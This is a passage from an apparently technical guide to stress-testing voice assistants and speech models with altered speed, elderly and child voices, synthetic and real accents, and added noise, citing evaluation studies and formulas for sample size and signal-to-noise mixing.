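| GPT-4o-Audio | −47.0 | −2.0 | −15.4 | +4.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | −41.3 | −2.0 | −3.8 | 0.0 |
| Baichuan-Audio | −17.0 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | −13.9 | +0.4 | −5.4 | −6.0 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | −9.1 | −0.4 | −3.3 | +2.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | −3.9 | −3.0 | −42.9 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −3.1 | +0.2 | −22.9 | −0.9 |
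| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0 | −2.2 | −0.4 | +2.6 |

Volume again made little difference, but speed affected some models far more than others. Three lost more than 40 points and three lost less than 4. The speed test has only 46 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but chance can't explain a loss of 47 points. The test compares a single group of fast recordings with the originals, so it can't show the speed at which accuracy starts to drop.

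*PolySpeech-100* tested more moderate speeds on four models, including MiMo-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, and generally found smaller losses from speed than from noise. MiMo-Audio may therefore have a threshold above 1.2 times normal speed, though the two tests use different tasks and languages. Fun-Audio-Chat lost 8.8 points on dialects at 1.2 times normal speed, so a model's threshold may be lower for unfamiliar speech.

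Some newer models tolerate very fast speech, but others still fail badly, so evaluators can't assume that a recent model has no threshold. They have to measure the thresholds of Qwen3.8-Omni and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are newer than all nine models in the table.

The pattern also depends on what the evaluator measures. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 times normal speed. Models agreed more with fast speech than with normal speech in 81% of the comparisons, and less with slow speech than with normal speech in 83%. The study describes the influence of speed as gradual, so a model might become less reliable before its ordinary scores start to drop.

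The losses with elderly speakers in VCB Bench are harder to reconcile with VoiceBench, where cloned voices up to the age of 80 had little effect. Kimi-Audio lost 43 points with real elderly speakers but only 4 with fast speech, so a model that handles fast speech can still do badly with elderly speakers. VCB Bench and VoiceBench differ in language and in most of the models they tested, and the elderly speakers in VCB Bench were different people from those in its ordinary recordings. Cloning may also leave out some of what makes old people's speech difficult for models.

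*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared real speech with clones from Qwen3-TTS and three other systems. Qwen3-TTS matched the general pitch of men's and women's voices well, but was weaker on timing. All three listeners noticed that people vary their pace within a sentence, while clones usually keep it steady. A clone of an 80-year-old may therefore have the right hoarseness but lack the uneven delivery, though the study did not test elderly voices separately.

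"Older" also needs a definition. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced WildASR, which tests speech recognisers on recordings of real people. On older speakers, seven recognisers had word error rates of 0.2–2.9% in English and character error rates of 18.6–52.6% in Chinese. But the English speakers were aged 50 and over, while the Chinese recordings came from a collection of very old people's speech, so age may explain as much of the gap as language does.

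### Why a higher pitch does not make a child's voice

Raising the pitch of an adult's voice does not turn it into a child's voice. Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. The vocal tract, which runs from the vocal folds to the lips, then strengthens certain frequencies, called resonances or formants, and listeners use these to tell vowels apart. A simple model treats the tract as an even tube, closed at one end, with its lowest resonance at

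frequency = speed of sound / (4 × length of the tube)

A 17 cm vocal tract, typical of a man, has its lowest resonance at about 515 Hz, taking the speed of sound as 350 metres per second. For a child's 12 cm tract, the lowest resonance is about 730 Hz, and the higher resonances are also about 40% higher than the man's. Raising only the pitch of a man's voice produces something closer to a man speaking falsetto than to a child. Playing the recording faster raises both the pitch and the resonances, but it also speeds up the speech, and young children generally talk more slowly than adults.

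Besides size, *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues, 2026) lists several other differences between children's and adults' speech, including speaking rate, the way neighbouring sounds blend, more frequent hesitations and less precise pronunciation. VoiceBench's high-pitched condition therefore can't show how well an assistant would understand children. Neither can its cloned voices, because the youngest speakers were 20.

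### Synthetic and real child speech

Tay and colleagues compared real English child speech with synthetic versions that Qwen3-TTS generated from the same transcripts. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech. The seven recognisers in WildASR averaged 4.1% on clean recordings of people reading English aloud, so the synthetic child speech was about as easy to recognise as ordinary read speech.

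It matters whether the synthetic voices were meant to sound like children. Tay and colleagues report that the synthetic samples captured "coarse acoustic cues (e.g., pitch)" but lacked the hesitations and unstable articulation of the real ones. This suggests the voices were at least high-pitched and probably meant to sound childlike, but the researchers don't say how they made them. Qwen3-TTS can clone a speaker, and according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) it can also create a new voice from a written description.

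If the synthetic voices were childlike, the comparison shows that they lacked most of what makes children hard to understand. If they were adult voices, the 18-point gap combines two differences, child against adult and real against synthetic, and does not measure how well TTS can imitate a child. The real recordings may also have had more background noise, although Tay and colleagues removed the noisiest. To separate these effects, an evaluator would need the same sentences from real adults, real children, cloned adults and cloned children.

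Goodarzi and colleagues remove the main uncertainty, because they definitely cloned children. They took one clip of about four seconds from each child and used a TTS system called OmniVoice to generate new speech in that child's voice. The clips came from two collections, one of children aged 7–12 telling stories from pictures and one of pupils talking to a science tutor. A small version of Whisper had these error rates:

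| Collection | Real children | Cloned children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture stories | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Science tutoring | 22.2% | 8.2% |

Part of this gap comes from the text rather than the voices. Goodarzi and colleagues removed "um" and "uh" and left out long passages before generating the speech, which made the synthetic sets easier to transcribe. Tay and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical transcripts.

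A second result suggests that the clones also sounded different from real children. When Goodarzi and colleagues trained Whisper on cloned storytellers, its error rate fell from 7.7% to 2.1% on new cloned speech, but only from 19.8% to 16.4% on real children. Training on real storytellers lowered the error rate on real children to 8.8%. The clones evidently lacked much of what Whisper needed to learn about children's speech. A good score on cloned child voices is therefore weak evidence that a product will work for children, and any such claim needs recordings of real children.

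Children's voices in VCB Bench had little effect on most models' performance, so real child speech is not always difficult either. Professional writers wrote the requests for that test, and a recording company collected the speech. WildASR's English recordings include spontaneous speech, and the children in its Chinese recordings were only three to five years old. Evaluators should report the children's ages and whether they were reading or talking freely, because "child speech" covers both easy and very hard recordings.

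### How many voices a group needs

As with accent, it takes several voices to separate the effect of age from that of the individual speaker, and VoiceBench's two per age group are too few. If one of the 70-year-olds mumbles, that could look like an effect of age, while two unusually clear speakers could hide a real one. Even when age was not under test, scores for CosyVoice's male and female voices differed by 0.12 points on the five-point scale, averaged over six assistants, and by 0.28 for VITA.

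Adding questions does not solve this. A thousand questions measure how well a model understands one particular 70-year-old very precisely, but they still come from one person. For a claim about a group, the number of speakers matters most. If there are enough questions per speaker, the uncertainty in the difference between two groups is roughly

standard error = s × √(2 / k)

where s is the standard deviation of speakers' average scores within a group, and k is the number of speakers in each group.

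Suppose s is 0.1 points. With two speakers per group, the standard error is also 0.1. Two speakers give a poor estimate of how much people vary, so the observed difference would have to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2, the evaluator needs about 6 speakers per group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 17 per group, and detecting 0.05 takes about 64.

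About 20 voices per age group, half male and half female, is a reasonable minimum for claiming that a model does worse with older people. Voice cloning makes this affordable. Tests of speed, pitch and volume can use fewer voices because each altered voice is compared with its original. They still need several because raising the pitch may hurt the model's performance more when a voice is already high.

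### Choosing a varied set of voices

Picking 20 voices by ear takes time and may produce several that sound alike. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), a test of voice assistants in English and six Indian languages, automated the choice. A neural network converted each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. Similar voices should have embeddings that lie close together.

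They then applied farthest-point sampling. The program picks the first voice at random. It then measures the distance from each remaining voice to the nearest voice already chosen, and adds the voice with the greatest distance. It repeats this step until it has enough voices. For example, suppose voice A is chosen first, and B, C and D lie at distances of 2, 5 and 6 from it. The program adds D. If B is 5 from D but C is only 1, it adds B next, because C is almost the same as D.

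Jain and colleagues repeatedly chose 20 recordings from a pool of 1,000, and farthest-point sampling produced more widely spaced sets than random choice or two other methods. This is unsurprising, because they measured success by the distance to the nearest chosen voice, which is almost exactly what farthest-point sampling is designed to increase.

The embeddings determine whether the chosen voices differ in useful ways. Jain and colleagues used a network trained on VoxLingua107, a dataset for identifying languages. In a pool of several languages, recordings of two similar voices may therefore be far apart because one is in Tamil and the other in English. Embeddings can also reflect the microphone or background noise, in which case the method will tend to pick bad recordings. An evaluator should use a network trained to tell speakers apart, remove poor recordings, and then choose voices separately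 within each age and sex group.

Farthest-point sampling favours unusual voices by design. This helps find weaknesses, but the average score will not represent ordinary users. To get a representative average, the evaluator should choose speakers at random within each group.

The finished test speech may also be less varied than the source recordings. For English, Jain and colleagues generated speech with ElevenLabs, a commercial TTS system, then used voice conversion to make it sound like the chosen speakers. Voice conversion usually keeps the timing of the original, so 20 converted voices may have much the same delivery. Baroudi and colleagues also found that the pitch of clones drifts from that of the person they should imitate. Recomputing the embeddings from the finished speech would show whether the voices have become too similar.

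Cloning can also introduce mistakes in the words. Qwen3-TTS can use a transcript of the sample clip, which helps it copy the sound of the voice when the clip is clean. Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript and flagged generated clips whose length suggested repeated or invented words. They flagged 65% of clips when the transcript had three words, but fewer than 20% when it had more than eight, though many flags were false alarms. Recognisers make many errors on children's speech, so a person should check the transcript of every child's clip before cloning the voice.

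## Changing the accent

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation that a speaker usually shares with a region or community. It includes rhythm and intonation as well as vowels and consonants. A dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary, so a test in which every voice reads the same script covers accents but not dialects. Evaluators can get accented speech in four ways.

| Method | What stays the same | What is lost or uncertain |
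| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock TTS voice with an accent label | Words, speech software, sound quality | The speaker changes too, and the label may be wrong |
| Clone of an accented speaker | Words, speech software | The speaker changes too, and the accent may weaken |
| Accent conversion of a recording | Words and speaker, if the conversion works | The requested accent may not appear, and some words may be garbled |
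| Real speakers | Words, if everyone reads the same script | The accent is genuine, but speaker, microphone and room all change, and recording is expensive |

### Stock voices and their labels

Many TTS services offer ready-made voices with labels such as "Indian" or "Australian". An evaluator can use them to generate thousands of spoken questions at little cost, but people who have the labelled accent may not recognise it in the voice.

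*It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 stock voices from the services Speechify and ElevenLabs. Each of the 250 listeners heard voices labelled with the listener's own accent, without knowing this, and picked the accent from a list of five. The table shows how often they picked the labelled accent.

| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 98% | 100% |
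| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners who disagreed with a label mostly heard a British or American accent instead. An evaluator who used the ElevenLabs voices to compare Indian with American accents would therefore have compared mostly British- and American-sounding voices. The voices date from 2024, and there were at most three per service for each accent and pitch, so these percentages may not apply to current voices. Some labels are also very broad. Speechify's "African" voices represented Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, and a Nigerian listener may not recognise a Kenyan accent.

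Listeners rated the ElevenLabs voices higher in quality than the Speechify voices, perhaps partly because so many of the ElevenLabs voices sounded American or British. A high quality rating therefore doesn't mean that a voice has the right accent.

Stock voices can also exaggerate an accent. One Indian interviewee told Michel and colleagues that a voice assistant's Indian voice was "extremely typical" but unlike the interviewee's own speech. A model that fails on an exaggerated accent may still work well for most real Indian speakers.

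### Real and synthetic accents in VoiceBench

VoiceBench has two accent tests, one with real speech and one with synthetic speech. For the first, Chen and colleagues used SD-QA, which has recordings in 11 accents: Australian, British, Irish, Kenyan, New Zealand, Nigerian, North Indian, South Indian, Philippine, South African and American. For the second, they used stock voices from Google's TTS and MeloTTS to read AlpacaEval questions in Australian, British, American and Indian accents.

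In both tests, each assistant did about equally well with Australian, British and American accents but noticeably worse with Indian ones. In the real recordings, the assistants also did worse with Philippine accents. The pipeline handled accents best, and VITA's performance varied the most between them.

The drops were larger with real speech. Chen and colleagues suspect that synthetic accents lose some of their features and drift towards standard English, which makes them easier for the models. This is plausible, since listeners rejected some of the labels in the study of stock voices, but the two VoiceBench tests also differ in other ways. One misheard name can ruin the answer to a factual question in SD-QA, while a model can often answer AlpacaEval's open questions well after missing a word. The scoring also differed, as did the real speakers' microphones and rooms. Any of these differences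 could have made the drops larger with real speech, even if the synthetic accents were perfect.

### Do clones weaken an accent?

A cloned voice should keep an accent better than a stock voice does, because the software has a recording of the accent to imitate. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) notes that cloning also reproduces the speaker's timbre, and that controlling timbre and accent separately is still difficult. A comparison of cloned accents therefore needs about 20 voices per group, as with age.

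Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, tested how cloning affects accented voices. They chose 20 speakers each from collections of heavily accented and standard Mandarin. Three commercial systems, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, cloned each speaker from about 20 seconds of speech. The clones then read sentences that their speakers had recorded. The final analysis used ratings from 67 listeners on how easy each recording was to understand and how similar each clone was to the original speaker.

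The clones were easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speakers. Listeners also found the clones of accented speakers less faithful than those of standard speakers, although this difference was not statistically significant for ElevenLabs. Both results fit the idea that cloning weakens an accent, which would make the speech clearer to people unfamiliar with the accent but less like the original speaker.

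Speaker embeddings, the numerical summaries of a voice described in the previous section, did not reflect this. With ECAPA-TDNN, a common embedding model, the average distance between original and clone was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard speakers. But two real clips of one person also differ, and they differed more for the accented speakers. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted each speaker's own variability:

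clone divergence = average distance between original and clone − average distance between originals

The subtraction gave a divergence of 0.074 for accented speakers and 0.079 for standard speakers. None of the five embedding models tested showed a significant difference between the groups after it. With only 20 speakers per group, the comparison could have missed a real difference. For ECAPA-TDNN, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 either way, more than half the divergence. Even so, an evaluator who relied on adjusted embeddings would not have known that the accented clones were less faithful.

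Nobody rated the strength of the accents, so the study does not prove that they weakened. The accented collection consists of conversational speech, while the standard one was designed for building TTS systems. Some of the larger gain for accented speech may therefore have come from turning casual speech into careful reading. The standard speakers were also easier to understand from the start, so they had less room to improve.

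These results make Chen and colleagues' explanation more likely, but they can't show how much of the VoiceBench gap it accounts for. They concern Mandarin clones and human listeners, whereas VoiceBench tested models on English stock voices. A direct test would give models the same English questions in recordings of Indian speakers and in clones of those speakers' voices.

Michel and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by playing 26 English speakers clones of their own voices. How the clones got the accent wrong depended on the software. Eight people said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five said that it had given them the wrong one. With ElevenLabs, they more often complained that the clone overemphasised their accent or sounded filtered.

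ElevenLabs also copied accents better overall. In a separate survey, listeners rated its clones 78.5% accurate on average, compared with 69% for Speechify's, even though far fewer of ElevenLabs' stock voices matched their labels. Evaluators therefore can't judge the quality of a company's clones by its stock voices, or the reverse.

Voice cloning preserves some accents better than others. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026) cloned two Scottish and two Australian speakers with two TTS systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. Listeners from the same region compared each clone with a real recording of the same sentence and rated how similar the accents were. Ratings averaged 2.81–3.16 for the Australian voices but only 1.98–2.54 for the Scottish ones. Listeners did give the Scottish voices good ratings when more of the accent remained. SPARC, a voice conversion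 system that rebuilds the recording instead of generating speech from text, scored 3.57 and 3.91 for those voices.

### Converting a recording to another accent

Accent conversion is a kind of voice conversion that changes the pronunciation but keeps the speaker's voice. In principle it gives the best control of the four methods, because the evaluator can compare the same person saying the same words in two accents. But much of the recent work on it has aimed to make foreign-accented English sound American, which is the opposite of what a stress test needs.

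*AccentCanvas* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts accents in both directions. Its developers trained it mainly on recordings of people with different accents reading the same sentences. They compared it with three other systems at giving American speech a non-native accent, and measured the results in several ways. A classifier estimated how likely the speech was to have a US accent, before and after conversion. Listeners rated, from 1 to 5, how close the accent was to that of a real recording.

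For a third measure, which they call accent arrival, a program turned each converted recording into a sequence of numbered sound units. It compared this sequence with those of real speakers from each accent group saying the same sentence, using the formula

similarity = length of longest common subsequence / length of longer sequence

A common subsequence is a series of units that occur in the same order in both recordings, though not necessarily next to each other. The program assigned each converted recording to the most similar accent group. Arrival is the share of converted recordings that it assigned to the requested accent.

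| System | Change in US-accent probability | Arrival | Listeners' accent rating | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AccentCanvas | −0.207 | 13.3% | 3.44 | 17.1% |
| RWA | −0.260 | 6.7% | 1.22 | 3.4% |
| TokAN | −0.028 | 4.2% | 2.51 | 5.8% |
| Vevo-Style | −0.398 | 3.3% | 3.09 | 6.5% |

Vevo-Style moved speech furthest from a US accent but had the lowest arrival, and Korean speakers were rarely the closest match for its output. An evaluator who checked only that the speech no longer sounded American would have chosen Vevo-Style and labeled the results "Korean-accented English".

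Even 13.3% is low, since random assignment would be right about 14% of the time if American speech formed a seventh group alongside the six accents in the non-native recordings. Arrival may be too strict a measure, because listeners gave AccentCanvas a middling rating. But when AccentCanvas converted non-native speech to an American accent, arrival was 84.4%. Moving towards standard English is evidently much easier than moving away from it, which fits the drift that Chen and colleagues suspect in synthetic accents.

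The training data had a large effect. When Kim and colleagues trained the conversion only on synthetic pairs, arrival at non-native accents fell to 1.7%. When they used only real recordings, paired one to one, it rose to 21.7%, but the word error rate was 26.4%.

Such high error rates are hard to interpret in a stress test. A recogniser may make more mistakes because the accent is stronger or because the conversion has garbled the words, and the WER doesn't show which. People therefore have to confirm that the words are still clear. If the converter can also produce the speaker's original accent, that version makes a better baseline than the untouched recording, as with changes of speed and pitch.

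### Who should check an accent

Ideally, the people who check an accent should have it themselves, because listeners from elsewhere can miss large errors. In *Accent Vector* (2026), most listeners lived in the United States, and they often confused synthetic German, French and Spanish accents with one another. They could tell that the speech sounded foreign, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the accent matches its label.

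The same cloning system can get very different ratings from different listeners. *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) tested 15 cloning systems on ten English accents with 25 listeners, 19 of them American. MaskGCT had the best accent rating, at 4.48 out of 5, not far below the 4.68 for real recordings. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, Scottish listeners gave MaskGCT's Scottish voices average ratings of 2.48 and 2.54. The two studies used different voices and reference recordings, so the choice of listeners may not explain the whole two-point gap. But a high rating from a mostly American panel is clearly not enough to approve a Scottish voice.

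Huang and colleagues also found that listeners gave higher accent ratings to speakers who shared their own accent, averaging 4.24 against 3.96 for other speakers. This is weak evidence that local listeners are too lenient, because the panel had only one Scottish listener and three English ones. The result mostly reflects Americans rating American voices, which the software may have reproduced best. Real recordings also got higher ratings from listeners with the same accent, so it helps to include some for comparison.

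Automatic checks can't replace these listeners. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between embedding similarity and listeners' accent ratings when they averaged the results for each system, but only 0.34 for individual recordings. In Zhong and colleagues' study, similarity scores from the two speaker-embedding models had correlations of −0.32 and −0.09 with the accent ratings, so greater similarity did not mean a closer accent. Embeddings may help an evaluator choose between cloning systems, but they are a poor way to approve particular voices.

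*How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) used UTMOS, a program that predicts how natural listeners will find a recording, to score real Japanese speakers of English. Less proficient speakers tended to get lower scores. Deleting recordings with low UTMOS scores would therefore tend to remove the strongest accents and make the test easier.

A good check is a blind test like the one for stock voices, in which listeners from the region name the accent without seeing the label. Some of the recordings should be of real people, to show how often listeners recognise the genuine accent. With 15 listeners per voice, a recognition rate of 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a voice that almost nobody recognises.

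Listeners then compare the synthetic voice with a real recording of the same sentence. Zhong and colleagues had people rate the voice and the accent separately, then mark the parts of words that sounded different. Most listeners noticed, for example, that the clone pronounced "futile" differently. Marking is useful because people find it hard to judge an accent apart from the voice. SPARC changed one Australian woman's voice so much that listeners gave it the lowest accent rating of the three systems, even though they marked fewer pronunciation differences in SPARC's version than in the clones.

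Listeners agreed only modestly on which parts to mark (0.18–0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so one or two listeners are not enough.

Whether the words are clear is a separate question, and people from the region may find them clear simply because they know the accent. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region for this reason. That was sensible for measuring how well outsiders understood the speech, but outsiders were not the right people to judge whether the accents were authentic. An evaluator should use both groups and keep recordings of genuine accents that outsiders find difficult, as long as people who know the accent can follow them.

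### Mishearing a speaker and treating one differently

A model may give a worse answer to an accented question because it got the words wrong. It may also recognize the words correctly and still answer differently because of how the speaker sounds. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) distinguish failed interactions, such as off-topic replies, from coherent answers that contain stereotypes or different advice. Better speech recognition should reduce failed interactions, but it won't stop a model from giving different advice when it has recognized the words correctly.

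If a pipeline passes only the transcript to the language model, the model treats two accents the same whenever their transcripts are identical. But an end-to-end model's answers can depend on the accent even when it can transcribe every word.

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speaker's accent affects how helpful a model's answers are. They wrote 40 questions about situations such as asking for a raise or looking for a flat, and made a second version of each with hesitations. The voice-cloning system MegaTTS3 read both versions in six accents, with one male and one female voice for each accent. Three end-to-end models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, gave 2,880 answers, and the researchers compared their helpfulness in four ways.

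| Method | Judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score each answer from 1 to 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | No significant effect of accent (p = 0.33) |
| Choose the better of two answers | Gemini 3 Flash | Answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192 (p = 0.007) |
| Choose the best and worst of six | Gemini 3 Flash | No accent differed significantly from US English |
| Choose the best and worst of four | 18 people | Answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices were significantly worse than those to US voices |

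The scores from 1 to 5 were bunched around 3, so small differences could easily have been lost. Direct comparisons are more sensitive because the judge has to choose. The human judges saw only the written answers and didn't know which accent had produced them, so prejudice against the voices can't explain their choices.

Two voices per accent are too few to attribute differences in the results to accent. The human judges liked the answers to Indian voices best, ahead of those to US voices. This could as easily reflect the two particular Indian speakers, or how well MegaTTS3 cloned them, as a preference for Indian accents. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of accent from the effects of the speaker and of synthesis errors.

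The accents may also have been weak. The study does not report whether listeners with these accents checked the recordings. When the researchers asked the three models to name the accents in 180 recordings, 171 of the answers were US English. Whisper's WER was almost the same for all six accents, between 10.8% and 11.5%. The researchers measured WER to show that speech quality was similar across accents, but weak accents would produce the same result.

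Some models misheard the speakers more than others. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed all six accents well, with WERs of 5.8–9.1%. LFM2-Audio had a WER of 57.4% with Eastern European voices and 15.1% with British ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Its helpfulness also varied more between accents, by 0.59 points compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. Some of the overall difference may therefore come from mishearing, and evaluators should report results separately for each model.

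The results also depend on what is measured. Across the three models, Eastern European women received the least helpful answers of any group. But *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, which used the same cloned voices, found that LFM2-Audio's answers to these women were closer to the topic of the question than its answers to Eastern European men, and 18 words shorter on average. An answer can be on topic but too short to help, so an evaluator who checked only for off-topic replies would have missed this problem.

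Using real speakers avoids the doubt about whether synthetic accents are strong enough. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) uses 406 recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same English paragraph. The speakers' first languages are Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. The study gave the recordings to twelve models and tested them on five tasks, including suggesting hobbies for the speaker and reviewing the speaker as a job candidate.

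Lin and colleagues then measured how much the answers differed between groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. With two groups, a model would score 20 if it suggested cooking to 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and hiking to everyone else. The average score was 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for job reviews, and only one model had a significant accent effect in the job reviews. In a second collection, where 24 people each read the same 400 sentences, seven models had significant effects in the job reviews, but the average score across all twelve models was only 2.0.

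The low scores for job reviews are not good evidence of fairness. Most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay, so there was little room for differences. A test of hiring advice would need candidates whose answers clearly deserve different ratings.

A high score doesn't always mean that a group got worse service, since a different hobby suggestion may be just as good. All the speakers had learned English as a second language, so the study can't show whether they were treated worse than native speakers. It does show that answers can vary with the speaker's background even when the words are the same, although differences in recording equipment between groups might explain some of the variation.

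The significance test in *VIBE* is worth copying. Lin and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the speakers among the accent groups and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. They kept each person's recordings together, so the sample size was the number of speakers rather than the number of sentences.

An accent can also help a model. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) tested models on questions about particular Asian cultures, asked in synthetic standard English and in national accents. Qwen's accuracy was 2.8% higher with an Indonesian accent and 3.6% higher with a Japanese one. The researchers think the accent gives the model a clue about which country the question concerns, though gains of this size could be partly due to chance. Questions whose answers depend on the country are therefore a poor test of how well a model understands accents. For example, if a speaker with an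 Indian accent asks "What number do I call in an emergency?", a model that gives the Indian number may be making a sensible guess.

The evaluator can separate mishearing from different treatment by having the model answer its own transcripts, as in the multi-turn study. Suppose the model scores five points lower with Indian voices than with American ones. If the gap is just as large with transcripts, misheard words are the likely cause. If the transcripts are equally accurate and the gap disappears, the model may be responding to the accent itself, or it may be failing to use words it can transcribe, like Muse Spark in long conversations. The answers can help distinguish these explanations. A reply about the wrong subject suggests a failure of understanding, while relevant replies with consistently different advice suggest different treatment.

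## Adding noise, clipping and telephone distortion

Noise and distortion are easier to control than an accent, because the evaluator can add them to a finished recording. Most mistakes come from setting the wrong level or from testing one kind of noise and assuming the results apply to all the others.

### Mixing noise at a chosen level

To mix noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the evaluator first measures how strong the speech and the noise are. The usual measure is the root mean square (RMS): square every sample, average the squares and take the square root. The evaluator then multiplies every sample of the noise by

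gain = (speech RMS / noise RMS) × 10^(−SNR / 20)

and adds the result to the speech. Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.1, the noise has 0.05 and the target is 10 dB. The gain is 2 × 0.316, or 0.632, which lowers the noise to 0.0316. Power depends on the square of the RMS, so the speech now has (0.1 / 0.0316)², or ten times, the power of the noise. If the sum exceeds the largest value the file can store, the evaluator has to turn down the speech and the noise together, or the peaks will distort.

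Pauses complicate this. Suppose a ten-second clip contains five seconds of speech and five of silence. Silence adds almost no power, so the average power of the whole clip is half that of the speech alone. Noise set 10 dB below the whole-clip average is then 13 dB below the speech, and the test is easier than its label. In general,

SNR during speech = whole-clip SNR − 10 × log₁₀(share of the clip that contains speech)

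The error also differs between voices. A speaker who pauses a lot gets quieter noise than one who talks without a break, and may therefore seem easier to understand. The evaluator should use voice-detection software to find where someone is talking, and measure the speech RMS only there. *MedSonor* (2026), a study of medical speech models, uses the whole input instead, but it labels its levels of 14.0 and 4.4 dB as whole-input values, so readers know which definition applies.

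Noise recordings contain silence too. If a dog barks once in five seconds, the average level is low, so scaling the recording by that average makes the bark extremely loud. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants in group conversations, trims each short sound to its loudest part.

An unclear label for the noise level can make a result useless to others. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) added "-10dB" white noise to recordings of three researchers with different accents. The WER of their best recogniser on Australian speech rose from 5.1% to 10.9%. But "-10dB" could mean that the noise had ten times the power of the speech or a tenth of it.

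### What each kind of noise tests

| Noise | Example | What it mainly tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | Hiss from a faulty microphone | Recognising speech under a steady sound |
| Recorded everyday noise | Traffic, rain, a vacuum cleaner | Coping with sounds that change in pitch and loudness |
| Babble | A full canteen | Picking out one voice from noise that resembles speech |
| Competing talkers | A television, or someone else in the room | Following the right person and ignoring other people's words |

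White noise has equal power at every frequency, whereas speech has most of its power at low frequencies. At a given SNR, white noise therefore mostly covers quiet, high-frequency consonants such as "s" and "f". White noise is easy to generate and repeat exactly, but few users talk over loud hiss. *VocalBench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, uses it to represent faulty equipment and uses recorded noise from the public MUSAN collection to represent background noise.

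*VocalBench-zh* (2025), the Chinese version of VocalBench, tested models with white noise and recorded noise at −5 dB, where the noise has about three times the power of the speech. Recorded noise lowered the scores of these three models more. Freeze-Omni kept 85% of its clean score with white noise but 67% with recorded noise, GLM-4-Voice kept 91% and 74%, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 kept 89% and 85%. A test that uses only white noise may therefore overestimate how well a model would work in a street or a kitchen.

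In VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues added white noise to the 199 AlpacaEval questions at several SNRs. The assistants with Whisper encoders were about equally robust, and the pipeline had only a slight advantage. Noise, echo and distortion together harmed performance more than changes of voice did, but this comparison depends on how strongly the researchers applied each change, since noise and speaking speed have no common scale. VoiceBench's public files contain only the clean speech, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *WildSpeech-Bench*, so anyone repeating the noise tests has to recreate the audio.

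White noise can also have little effect until it is very loud. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) tested two models at 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 dB. Their performance changed little down to 0 dB and then got much worse, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 dB would probably have missed the drop. The tasks included identifying animals and emotions, and the limit may be different for spoken questions.

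Babble is closer to what many users face. Billa added it at 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB. At 0 dB, Billa's main Whisper pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks that depend only on the words, while the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks.

*TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese test, separates babble from one or several background speakers because the words of competing talkers are intelligible. Zhang and colleagues compared background speech with other sounds in WildSpeech-Bench, which consists of 1,000 synthetic questions and 100 recorded ones. They mixed in either three random clips of people reading aloud or sounds from a collection that includes rain, coughing, keyboards and sirens. Both lowered the quality of the answers, but speech lowered it more.

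Intelligible words may not be the only reason background speech hurt the models more than other noise. People reading aloud talk almost continuously, while a cough or a car horn may not overlap any important word. The background speech may also have been louder, since the description of the mixing gives no SNR. To test the effect of the words, an evaluator could play the same speech backwards at the same level, which keeps its power and frequencies but makes it unintelligible.

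If another voice is loud enough, the model may answer the wrong person. Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, simulated a call in which the microphone picks up the far speaker's voice from the loudspeaker, at one to ten times the power of the user's voice. Whisper then tended to transcribe the far speaker. A language model sorted the transcripts by what the user wanted, such as a train ticket, and 84% of the time it chose a different category than it did for the clean recording.

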